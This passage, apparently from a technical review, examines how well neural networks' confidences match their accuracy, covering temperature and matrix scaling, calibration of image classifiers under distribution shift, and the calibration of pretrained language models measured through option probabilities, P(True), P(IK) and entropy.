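Matrix scaling could reproduce temperature scaling exactly by multiplying every logit by $1/T$, so its poor result must come from the fitting. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out images to fit them. It can overfit those images, much as the original network overfit its training set. On CIFAR-10, where it has only 110 parameters, it did almost as well as temperature scaling. On ImageNet it would need more than a million. Histogram binning has a milder version of the problem on CIFAR-100,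 since each class has only about 50 held-out images. It also assigns many classes the same probability, which can change the predicted class, and on ImageNet it raised the test error from 22.31% to 48.1%.

Vector scaling fits 200 parameters on CIFAR-100, yet the fitted multipliers are nearly the same for every class. Guo and colleagues conclude that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". This is consistent with the previous section's account, in which prolonged training inflates the scale of the logits.

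They also write that temperature scaling beat every other method on the image tasks, which overstates their results, since it had the lowest ECE for only 10 of the 15 image networks. Histogram binning did better on the CIFAR-10 ResNet in the table, with an ECE of 0.58% against 0.83%. But temperature scaling gave that network a lower log loss, 0.210 against 0.253, so the binned probabilities were worse overall. Berta and colleagues found the same pattern across the nearly 2,000 experiments in *CalArena*. Binning methods ranked well on ECE, which itself uses bins, but made the Brier score worse.

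On Reuters, only vector scaling reduced ECE, and temperature scaling raised it slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%. The network was already well calibrated and misclassified only 2.97% of the articles, so there was little miscalibration to correct. With 2,189 test articles, a difference of 0.06 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Log loss, which the temperature was fitted to reduce, fell slightly, from 0.102 to 0.099. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar case, in which temperature scaling raised the ECE of an almost calibrated image model from 0.035 to 0.043.

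Better ways of fitting matrix scaling have since changed the ranking. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) applies temperature scaling first and then fits a matrix, with penalties that keep the matrix from changing the outputs much when labelled data are scarce. On CIFAR-100, this lowered LeNet's log loss by 0.273, against 0.134 for temperature scaling alone. For the 110-layer ResNet, the reductions were 0.608 and 0.602. The matrix thus roughly doubled the improvement for LeNet, an older network, but barely increased it for the deep ResNet. Without penalties, matrix scaling raised the ResNet's log loss by 35. The penalized version also ranked first on average in *CalArena*'s multi-class tests. Temperature scaling is therefore no longer the best general method, but it still achieves most of the available gain on a deep, overconfident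 image network.

### What the fit depends on

Temperature scaling needs logits or an equivalent, such as log probabilities, which differ from the logits only by a constant that cancels in the softmax. A confidence that a language model states in words is harder to use. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) treats a stated confidence $s$ as a two-option prediction with probabilities $s$ and $1 - s$, then fits a temperature. On a set of medical questions, the best temperature was about 47.9, which compressed confidences between 0.5 and 1 into the range from 0.50 to 0.62. The ranking of answers by confidence did not change, so the model was no better at deciding which questions to decline.

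The labelled examples must also resemble the questions the model will be used on. Guo and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution, and a fitted temperature can fail when they don't. Having too few examples can also produce a bad temperature. If a classifier is right 98% of the time, a set of 50 held-out examples has a 36% chance of containing no errors. When there are no errors, the log loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the fit makes the classifier completely certain of every answer. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding slight regularization to prevent this.

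Even a large set of labels can be misleading if each item has only one, because this hides any disagreement about the right label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) fitted temperatures to single labels, then checked the results against the spread of many annotators' answers. A calibration gap remained in all nine combinations of model and data, and was roughly thirty times larger for text than for images. The models had at most 340 million parameters, so the size of the gap may be different in larger models.

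The choice of log loss as the target also matters. Karandikar and colleagues chose $T$ to minimize a smoothed version of ECE instead of log loss, and got lower ECE. Part of that improvement is expected, because they evaluated the result with nearly the same measure they had minimized.

Binned ECE can make any smooth correction look better than it is. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that with unlimited data, the binned error is never above the true error, because overconfidence and underconfidence inside a bin cancel. Small samples bias the estimate upward instead. Kumar, Liang and Ma recalibrated an ImageNet network with Platt scaling, which multiplies a logit by a fitted number, as temperature scaling does, but also adds a second fitted number. On 25,000 test images, 15 bins gave an RMS calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the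 true error was at least twice as high. An ECE of 1.26% after temperature scaling may therefore be too low, though the fall from 16.53% is far too large to be an effect of binning, and the log loss confirms the improvement.

### When one temperature is not enough

A single temperature moves all of a model's confidences in the same direction. In the first section's example, 60 answers had a confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them were right, while 40 had a confidence of 0.6 and 55% of them were right. If each question has two options, matching confidence to accuracy takes a temperature of 1.59 for the first group and 2.02 for the second. The single temperature that minimizes log loss across both groups is about 1.60, which gives confidences of 0.80 and 0.56 and cuts ECE from 0.08 to about 0.006.

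Suppose instead that 26 of the 40 less confident answers are right, rather than 22, so that the model is underconfident on them. The best temperature is then about 1.51. It corrects the first group, whose confidence falls to 0.81, but lowers the second group's confidence from 0.60 to 0.57, further from its accuracy of 65%. ECE falls only to about 0.04. The first group has more influence on the fitted temperature because it is larger and because its logits are further apart, so the temperature has more effect on it.

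Temperature scaling can't change a two-option confidence of exactly 0.5, because a logit gap of zero is still zero after division by $T$. Suppose the gap between the logits for answers A and B follows a normal distribution with variance 16, centred on 4 when A is right and on −4 when B is right. If the two answers are right equally often, Bayes' rule makes the true log odds of A exactly half the gap, so $T = 2$ corrects the confidence exactly. If A is right three times as often as B, the true log odds also include a constant, ln 3. At a gap of zero, the network then gives A a probability of 0.5 when the true value is 0.75. No temperature can correct this error, but Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant to the rescaled gap.

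Berta and colleagues derive the general result for normally distributed data. When the spread differs between the two classes, the ideal correction includes the square of the gap, so even Platt scaling is too simple. With more than two classes, it involves squares and products of the logits. Their derivation starts from a plain linear classifier, so the problem is not specific to deep networks.

Temperature scaling lacks the additive constant that Platt scaling has, which can limit how well it corrects the stated confidences of language models. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that Platt scaling often cut a variant of ECE from above 0.40 to below 0.03, and that temperature scaling reduced it less. But Platt scaling tended to do so by giving nearly every answer the same confidence, close to the overall accuracy. The paper favors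 temperature scaling because it kept more of the difference in confidence between answers.

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, identify a failure of temperature scaling that gets worse with the number of classes. Suppose some inputs are equally likely to belong to either of two classes, as when two bird species look alike in poor light. The correct probabilities are 0.5 for each of the two and zero for the rest. A network that has fitted its training set perfectly assigns nearly all the probability to one class for every training input. They assume it does the same for nearby inputs, so it will often give high confidence to the wrong class when the input is ambiguous.

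A higher temperature reduces the penalty for those mistakes, but it spreads probability over every class instead of just the two plausible ones. With 100 classes, a very high temperature gives each of the two 0.01 instead of 0.5. Chidambaram and Ge measure the remaining error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities. They prove that for such networks this error grows with the logarithm of the number of classes unless the overlap is negligible, even when the temperature is chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities. With many classes, the scaled network does no better, up to a constant factor, than giving every class the same probability. They also prove that a modified form of Mixup, which trains the network on blends of several examples with blended labels, keeps the error bounded on a narrower set of such problems.

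Their experiments are less convincing than the theorem. In one, the network had to separate two classes that overlapped almost completely, and its log loss was 4.30 after temperature scaling, against 0.82 with Mixup. A very high temperature would have given both classes a probability of 0.5 and a log loss of 0.69, so the fitted temperature must have been far from the best one. A likely explanation is that Chidambaram and Ge followed Guo and colleagues' implementation, which had a convergence fault that Berta and colleagues later found. The fault has since been fixed, and it doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes the best possible temperature.

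Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among corrections that multiply the logits by a matrix and add constants, only temperature scaling preserves the model's answer for every possible set of logits. A more flexible correction must therefore either risk changing some answers or be nonlinear, for instance by using a small network to choose a different temperature for each input.

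## Newer architectures, larger models and changed data (2019 onward)

The experiments in the last two sections mostly used test images that resembled the training images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on images, posts from online discussion groups and records of online adverts, then tested them on data that differed from the training data. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, and replaced a growing share of the adverts' category values with random ones. Accuracy and calibration got worse together, whichever method they used to improve the confidences.

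The table gives the median ECE over the altered versions of three test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.113 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling worked well on mildly distorted images, but its ECE was 0.18 or more on the worst quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets. The fitted temperature corrects only the network's overconfidence on the original data. In an earlier example, a two-class network had a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.92, and a temperature of 1.88 corrected it. Suppose that on blurred images its accuracy falls to 0.70, but its uncorrected confidence falls only to 0.95. The same temperature lowers that confidence to 0.83, which is still 0.13 too high. The blurred images need a temperature of about 3.5, and an engineer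 can't find it without labelled blurred images.

Temperature scaling made calibration worse on the adverts, possibly because the network was slightly underconfident on the original data. The best temperature would then have been below 1, which makes every prediction more extreme, and those predictions would have been overconfident on the adverts.

The most reliable method on images was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting weights. When the networks disagree about an unfamiliar image, averaging lowers the probability of the leading option without any refitting. Five networks gave most of the benefit. To test whether the ensemble did better only because it had more parameters, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks. The wider networks were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion.

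### 180 image classifiers

The main image results in that study came from LeNets and ResNets. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues evaluated 180 models from 16 families, where a family is usually one design in several sizes. They fitted a temperature for each model on 10,000 ImageNet images and measured ECE on another 40,000, using 100 equal-mass bins. They reported ECE before and after temperature scaling, because scaling removes simple overconfidence or underconfidence, which can hide differences between families that remain after scaling.

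Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers were among the best calibrated models, both before and after scaling. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines them through attention, which lets every patch draw on every other. An MLP-Mixer combines the patches with fully connected layers, and neither family relies on convolutions. Before scaling, the calibration of both families overlapped with that of BiT, a family of large ResNets, but after scaling, the vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT models of the same accuracy.

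Within most families, larger models had slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet images, the same direction as Guo and colleagues' claim about size. The increase was small compared with the gain in accuracy. In one pair of vision transformers, the larger model had an ECE of 0.017 and misclassified 11.8% of images, while the smaller had an ECE of 0.010 and misclassified 19.4%. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, a family trained on social media images with hashtags as labels, in which larger models had both lower ECE and higher accuracy. On distorted images, larger models had lower ECE in most families, especially after temperature scaling, because their ECE rose more slowly with distortion.

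Differences of this size are close to the smallest the measurement can detect. Each bin held 400 images, so the measured accuracy in a bin with 80% accuracy has a standard error of 2 percentage points. This noise raises ECE more for less accurate models. Minderer and colleagues found that ECE among BiT models could rise or fall with accuracy, depending only on the number of bins.

They also asked which model a hospital should prefer if it can refer uncertain cases to a doctor at a fixed cost. The largest BiT model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower than the smallest's, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. The more accurate model cost less to use at referral rates up to 70%. This result is weak evidence about badly miscalibrated models, since both of these had low ECE.

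To test the effect of pretraining data, they compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. They call this a 300-fold increase, though it is nearer 230-fold. After temperature scaling, the ECE of a 50-layer model was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. For a wider 101-layer model it was 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236, which varies more but shows no steady trend. They then varied the amount of data with the number of training steps fixed, and again found no significant effect. Longer pretraining, however, cut the 101-layer model's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

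Pretraining data may matter more when the test images are unfamiliar. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained classifiers, with 3 million to 600 million parameters, on several kinds of image. They then tested each classifier on a kind absent from its fine-tuning data, such as artworks after photographs, cartoons and sketches. ECE fell with more pretraining data. It also fell as models grew, almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Two model families, including MLP-Mixer, did not follow the general trend of accuracy and calibration improving with size.

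### Is architecture the cause?

Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture is a major cause of the differences between families. They reason that neither size nor pretraining can explain the difference, because no change to either gave a BiT model a vision transformer's combination of accuracy and ECE. But the families could also differ in data augmentation, regularization and other parts of their training. The pretraining experiments used only BiT, so they don't show how a vision transformer's calibration depends on its pretraining data.

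In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) compared models pretrained on the same data, a 21,000-class version of ImageNet. The models included two newer designs: Swin, a transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses features of transformers other than attention. The table shows ECE on ImageNet without temperature scaling, first with the test images resized and cropped in the same standard way for every model, then in the way recommended for each model.

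| Model | Type | Accuracy, standard | ECE, standard | ECE, recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, base size | Transformer | 78.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Swin, base size | Transformer | 84.7% | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| ConvNeXt, base size | Convolutional | 85.5% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| BiT, smallest | Convolutional | 74.0% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| BiT, largest | Convolutional | 78.2% | 9.4% | 6.3% |

Swin's ECE was about three times ConvNeXt's, so attention alone does not produce good calibration. Changing only how the test images were prepared cut the smallest BiT model's ECE by more than half.

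These figures don't directly contradict Minderer and colleagues, because their clearest differences appeared after temperature scaling. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) that temperature scaling made little difference to another version of Swin, so its miscalibration may not be just a matter of overall confidence.

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer that both had 85.5% accuracy and nearly 90 million parameters, and found that the ConvNeXt was better calibrated. They also tested versions of both architectures trained with CLIP, a method that teaches a model to match images with their captions. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the CLIP versions were more accurate but overconfident, while the ordinary versions were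 slightly underconfident. Minderer and colleagues had found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, but they tested OpenAI's original models, whereas Vishniakov and colleagues tested models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project.

Whether a classifier is a transformer or a convolutional network is therefore a poor guide to its calibration. Architecture may still have an effect, but none of these comparisons changed it while keeping the rest of the training the same.

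### The calibration generalization gap

Carrell and colleagues came closer to such a test with the synthetic images described earlier. They trained ResNets, vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and three other kinds of network on fixed sets of these images, without pretraining. Their analysis starts from an inequality that is always true:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \left|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\right|$$

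They call the last term the calibration generalization gap. If training ECE is close to zero and this gap is no larger than the difference between test and training error, as they usually observed, then approximately

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \left|\text{Error}_{\text{test}} - \text{Error}_{\text{train}}\right|.$$

The limit on the calibration gap held for every architecture throughout training. In another experiment, copies of one vision transformer were trained on 500 to 10,000 images, and their final ECE rose in proportion to their final test error. On this account, architecture, augmentation and the amount of data all affect calibration in the same way, by changing how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data.

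The results from the 180 classifiers are compatible with this rule but hardly test it. The larger vision transformer above misclassified 11.8% of test images. Even if it had made no mistakes on its training images, the rule would only limit its ECE to at most 0.118, and its measured ECE was 0.017. The rule also doesn't determine which of two models will be better calibrated. More pretraining data made BiT more accurate without reducing its ECE. It is unclear whether BiT's generalization gap also shrank, because the gap depends on training error and Minderer and colleagues took all their measurements on held-out images.

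The direction of Ovadia and colleagues' results is consistent with the rule, since distribution shift raises test error without changing training error. However, Carrell and colleagues didn't test the rule under distribution shift. The rule also limits only the size of the calibration error and doesn't determine whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident.

### Underconfident classifiers

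By 2025, some of the most accurate classifiers were underconfident. Hekler and colleagues compared a ResNet, an earlier vision transformer and a Swin with three newer models: ConvNeXt and two transformers, BEiT and EVA, whose pretraining included filling in hidden parts of images. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while the earlier vision transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 77%.

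A temperature below 1 easily corrects this kind of error on familiar data. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, slightly below the vision transformer's 0.021 after the same treatment.

Distribution shift also reduced the newer models' ECE, because their accuracy fell towards their low confidence. On ImageNet-V2, a test set other researchers collected later by the same procedure, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. Hekler and colleagues describe this as robustness. Minderer and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2021 in one underconfident family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, but argued that such models are biased towards a high level of shift and are worse calibrated when there is little or none.

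The temperature-scaling results partly support that criticism. Scaling on ordinary ImageNet images raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-strongest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the strongest, because it removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting the effect of the distortion. Under severe shift, the newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones after scaling, so their initial underconfidence can't explain all of their advantage.

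Label smoothing, a known cause of underconfidence, trains a network towards a target slightly below full certainty. With a typical setting, the target for the correct class is about 0.9. A network that matches this target and classifies every training image correctly has a training ECE of about 0.1, whereas Carrell and colleagues' rule relies on a training ECE close to zero. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family in Minderer and colleagues' main comparison trained with label smoothing. They also trained one network design with different amounts of smoothing. The smoothed versions had the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but after scaling the version without smoothing was best at every level of distortion. Smoothing had changed the overall level of confidence, and a fitted temperature does this better.

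Hekler and colleagues didn't isolate the cause in their newer models, but they suggest that architecture, pretraining data, augmentation or regularization could be responsible. Architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their ConvNeXt had an ECE of 9.4%, while Pinto and colleagues measured 2.9% for a ConvNeXt of the same size. The two models were probably trained separately, since their accuracies also differ (86.2% and 85.5%, respectively).

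The pattern also changed outside ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the architectures on datasets of ultrasound scans, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans, ranging from 780 to 109,309 images. ResNet and ConvNeXt were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. When the researchers distorted the skin photographs, ECE rose along with error for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the newer models' behaviour under shift on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar images, not from the architectures.

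### Vision-language models in 2026

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) says their calibration has been studied much less than that of classifiers, and lists several earlier reports of overconfidence. In one, models stated almost 100% confidence in objects that weren't in the picture. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that general-purpose models were overconfident on every set of medical image questions tested, and that larger models were no better.

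The newest models may be less overconfident. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues asked 19 models to judge whether each of 198 portraits was real or AI-generated and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The 14 models they tested in June 2026 were overconfident as a group, and the leading models released in July were less so.

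Kim and colleagues also write that the models have not matched human calibration, but by calibration they mainly mean the balance between "real" and "AI" answers. Claude Fable 5 detected all 132 AI-generated portraits but labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. A model with that bias could still be calibrated in the sense used here if it gave suitably low confidence to its doubtful "AI" answers. In practice, the models' confidence was mostly a poor guide to which of their answers were right. The improvement between June and July may not be due to better vision, because the study measured stated confidence, which also depends on a model's language training.

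## Why pretrained language models came to be called well calibrated (2020 onward)

Language models came to be called well calibrated at a time when researchers mostly thought larger networks were more overconfident. An early test used BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers that learn language by filling in hidden words in a large body of text. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) trained both further on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and which of four sentences best continues a description. It compared them with two smaller networks, DA and ESIM, which were trained on the same tasks but had not first learned from text in this way. All four were tested on data similar to their training data and on a related data set absent from training.

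The table gives ECE in percent, first on familiar data and then on unfamiliar data.

| Network | Parameters | Inference | Same meaning | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.4 million | 1.02 / 8.79 | 3.37 / 9.79 | 5.98 / 40.37 |
| ESIM | 4 million | 1.33 / 12.78 | 3.65 / 8.38 | 7.01 / 19.57 |
| BERT | 110 million | 2.54 / 7.03 | 2.71 / 8.51 | 2.49 / 12.62 |
| RoBERTa | 110 million | 1.93 / 3.62 | 2.33 / 9.55 | 1.76 / 11.93 |

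The pretrained networks usually had lower ECE, although DA did best on familiar inference questions. The pretrained networks were also far larger, more accurate and different in architecture, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining. BERT and RoBERTa are a better comparison because they share an architecture, but RoBERTa had more pretraining on more text. RoBERTa's ECE was lower on all three familiar data sets and two of the three unfamiliar ones.

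Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE to below 1% on familiar data, but only from 11.93% to 11.22% on the unfamiliar continuation task. The best temperature was 1.10 for the familiar descriptions and 2.77 for the unfamiliar ones. Label smoothing instead left ECE lower on the unfamiliar task (2.14%) than on the familiar one (8.81%).

All these networks had learned each task from labelled examples, and their confidence was a softmax probability over a few labels. The later claim that language models are well calibrated is more surprising, because it concerns base models that answer questions without being trained on labelled examples of the task.

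### Multiple-choice questions with visible options

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups. They also used four other question sets, including MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They took the probability a model gave to each option's letter as its confidence in that option.

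In this format, the largest models' points lay close to the diagonal on most of the tests, even on TruthfulQA, and ECE fell with model size in almost all cases. Accuracy also rose with size, but across the BIG-Bench tasks a model's accuracy on a task had no visible relation to its calibration on that task. Earlier studies of question answering had typically found that a model's probabilities needed correcting before they were well calibrated.

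The result depends heavily on the format, including whether the model gives a letter or writes the option out. Calibration was also better when the prompt contained five questions with their answers than when it contained none, although the examples don't change the model's weights.

Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt performance most. Choosing it correctly requires ruling out every other option, rather than just picking the most plausible one. Accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply, and even the 52-billion-parameter model gave the new option too little probability. Twenty examples in the prompt didn't fix this. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found a similar weakness, and fine-tuning aimed at it raised accuracy on such questions to 57.7%, still well below accuracy on the standard ones.

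Kadavath and colleagues then asked the models to judge whether a single answer was true, pairing each question once with its correct answer and once with a random wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. So it could often judge an answer without seeing the alternatives, which makes its trouble with "none of the above" harder to explain. Random wrong answers may be easier to reject than the full set of options.

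### P(True) and P(IK)

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model judge its own answers in the same true-or-false format, and called the probability it assigned to "True" P(True). Judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging answers written by people, because sampling favors answers to which the model already assigns high probability. Samples from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge.

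Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated, but it could still separate right answers from wrong ones. On arithmetic, for instance, nearly all answers scored above 50%, but the right ones scored higher. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, more on short answers than on code or worked maths solutions.

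Good calibration on the hardest tasks sometimes meant little. The smaller models got almost every maths word problem wrong, so they could be calibrated just by giving every answer a probability near zero.

P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. It requires training:

1. The model answers each training question 30 times.
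2. If 20 answers are right, the question enters the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".
3. An extra output, added to the model and read at the question's last token, learns to predict these labels under log loss. The rest of the model trains along with it.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the best prediction for that question is 20/30, or 0.67. When the largest model was trained on trivia questions, its P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often badly calibrated on other tasks. The table compares training on trivia alone with training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python functions. Neither version was trained on the maths word problems.

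| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

For this table, a question counted as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) separated known from unknown questions better on arithmetic than on trivia, but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic because its level of confidence had not transferred. On story completion the Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would give, because P(IK) was low for nearly every passage.

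Training on more tasks fixed most of this, but only on tests that the added tasks covered. On the maths word problems, P(IK) went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The Brier scores on these problems look better than they should, because the model got most of the problems wrong and a low P(IK) was therefore usually accurate.

P(IK) may also reflect a question's general difficulty more than a particular model's knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it answered correctly and 0.408 on those only the other did. The second model's averages were 0.477 and 0.409. P(IK) therefore depended partly on what each model knew, but the difference was only 6 or 7 percentage points. Adding relevant text to the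 prompt could change P(IK) much more. For a question about a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article containing the answer came first.

### Better calibration at chance accuracy

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked calibration over the course of pretraining. The study used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained all eight on the same text in the same order and saved copies throughout training.

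On ordinary next-token prediction, every model had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference. But on a test of factual knowledge, where the next token began a name in a Wikipedia passage, larger models were more accurate and better calibrated.

On MMLU, all eight models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, yet ECE fell with each increase in size. The larger models' confidences were lower and less spread out. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more aware of what they can't do.

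A simpler explanation is that the larger models' confidence may just have been closer to chance. Suppose two models each get 26% of the questions right, one with a confidence of 0.45 on every question and the other with 0.30. Their ECEs are 0.19 and 0.04, but neither is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The second is better calibrated only because its confidence is closer to chance. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure discrimination, so we can't tell from their results whether the larger models were less confident on the questions they got wrong.

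Calibration and accuracy also did not always improve together during training. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, ECE on next-token prediction fell very early and then stayed low, while accuracy kept rising. On MMLU, accuracy hardly changed, while ECE kept falling until the final checkpoint, when it rose. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) also reports that ECE fell during pretraining on artificial grammars.

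The trend with size is not universal. The LLaMA-2 and OPT model families followed it, but the first LLaMA models did not always do so. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when confidence is measured from sampled answers, a base model's calibration doesn't depend much on its size.

### Base models in 2025 and 2026

Later tests mostly confirm the multiple-choice result. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) includes reliability diagrams for MMLU in which open base models are visibly less overconfident than their instruction-tuned versions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports ECE on MMLU for six newer base models, using three ways of obtaining each model's confidence. It computes ECE over all four options, which tends to give lower values than scoring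 only the chosen one.

| Base model | Accuracy | ECE, option letters | ECE, P(True) | ECE, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.348 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.404 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.456 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.521 |

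All six models were fairly well calibrated when they answered with option letters. The larger model had the lower ECE in the Llama and Qwen families but not in Gemma. The same models were badly miscalibrated when they stated their confidence as a percentage. This isn't surprising for models trained only to continue text, but it means that a base model's stated confidence will be very different from its token probabilities.

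Gemma 3 4B had the lowest ECE in the table, 0.021 with P(True), but its Brier score was 0.188. One option in four is correct, so giving every option a probability of 25% would produce an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. The model's P(True) therefore contained almost no information about which options were right. Llama 3.1 70B had a similar ECE of 0.027 but a Brier score of 0.099, so its P(True) was both calibrated and informative.

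Free-text answers still gave worse calibration than answer letters in 2026. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) had models write out the category of a user's request and took the confidence from the probability of the generated text. On 500 requests, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5 had ECEs of 0.220 and 0.173. The models and task differ from those in the table, so the answer format may not explain the whole gap.

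*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) compared many measures of uncertainty in base and instruction-tuned models. On one set of questions, every model had an ECE of about 0.1 or less with at least one measure, but some models were poorly calibrated with nearly all the others. With most measures, the models were better calibrated than people who had answered the same questions.

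### What "well calibrated" covers

The favourable results for base models mostly concern a single prediction after text written by people. The probability a model gives to the next token, whether an ordinary word or the letter of a multiple-choice answer, roughly matches how often that token is correct. These results don't guarantee good calibration over a long text that the model writes itself, where each prediction depends on its earlier ones.

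Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested that case. Write $\hat{p}$ for the model's probability of a text, $\hat{Y}$ for a text the model generates and $Y$ for one that people wrote. The model is entropy calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln \hat{p}(\hat{Y})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln \hat{p}(Y)\right].$$

The left side is the model's entropy, or how uncertain its predictions are on text it generates. The right side is its log loss on human text. If a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its entropy is 0.325. If people use the more likely token only 80% of the time, its log loss is 0.545, and the model is overconfident. For a single token, this is a looser test than ECE because averages can match even when individual probabilities are wrong, but it also works for whole texts.

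Cao and colleagues gave base models from four families the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems, and had them continue the text. The entropy of the models' output started close to log loss, then rose as the text got longer, while log loss on the human text stayed flat or fell slightly. The models had become underconfident, and text with too much entropy tends to be incoherent.

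Their explanation is that errors accumulate. Sooner or later the model generates a rare token, which becomes part of the input for the next step and makes the following predictions worse. In a simplified version of this process, the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, and a model trained on $m$ tokens goes off track whenever it generates one that it saw only once. The chance of this at each step is proportional to

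$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

For ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. For the programming solutions, $\alpha$ was about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3.

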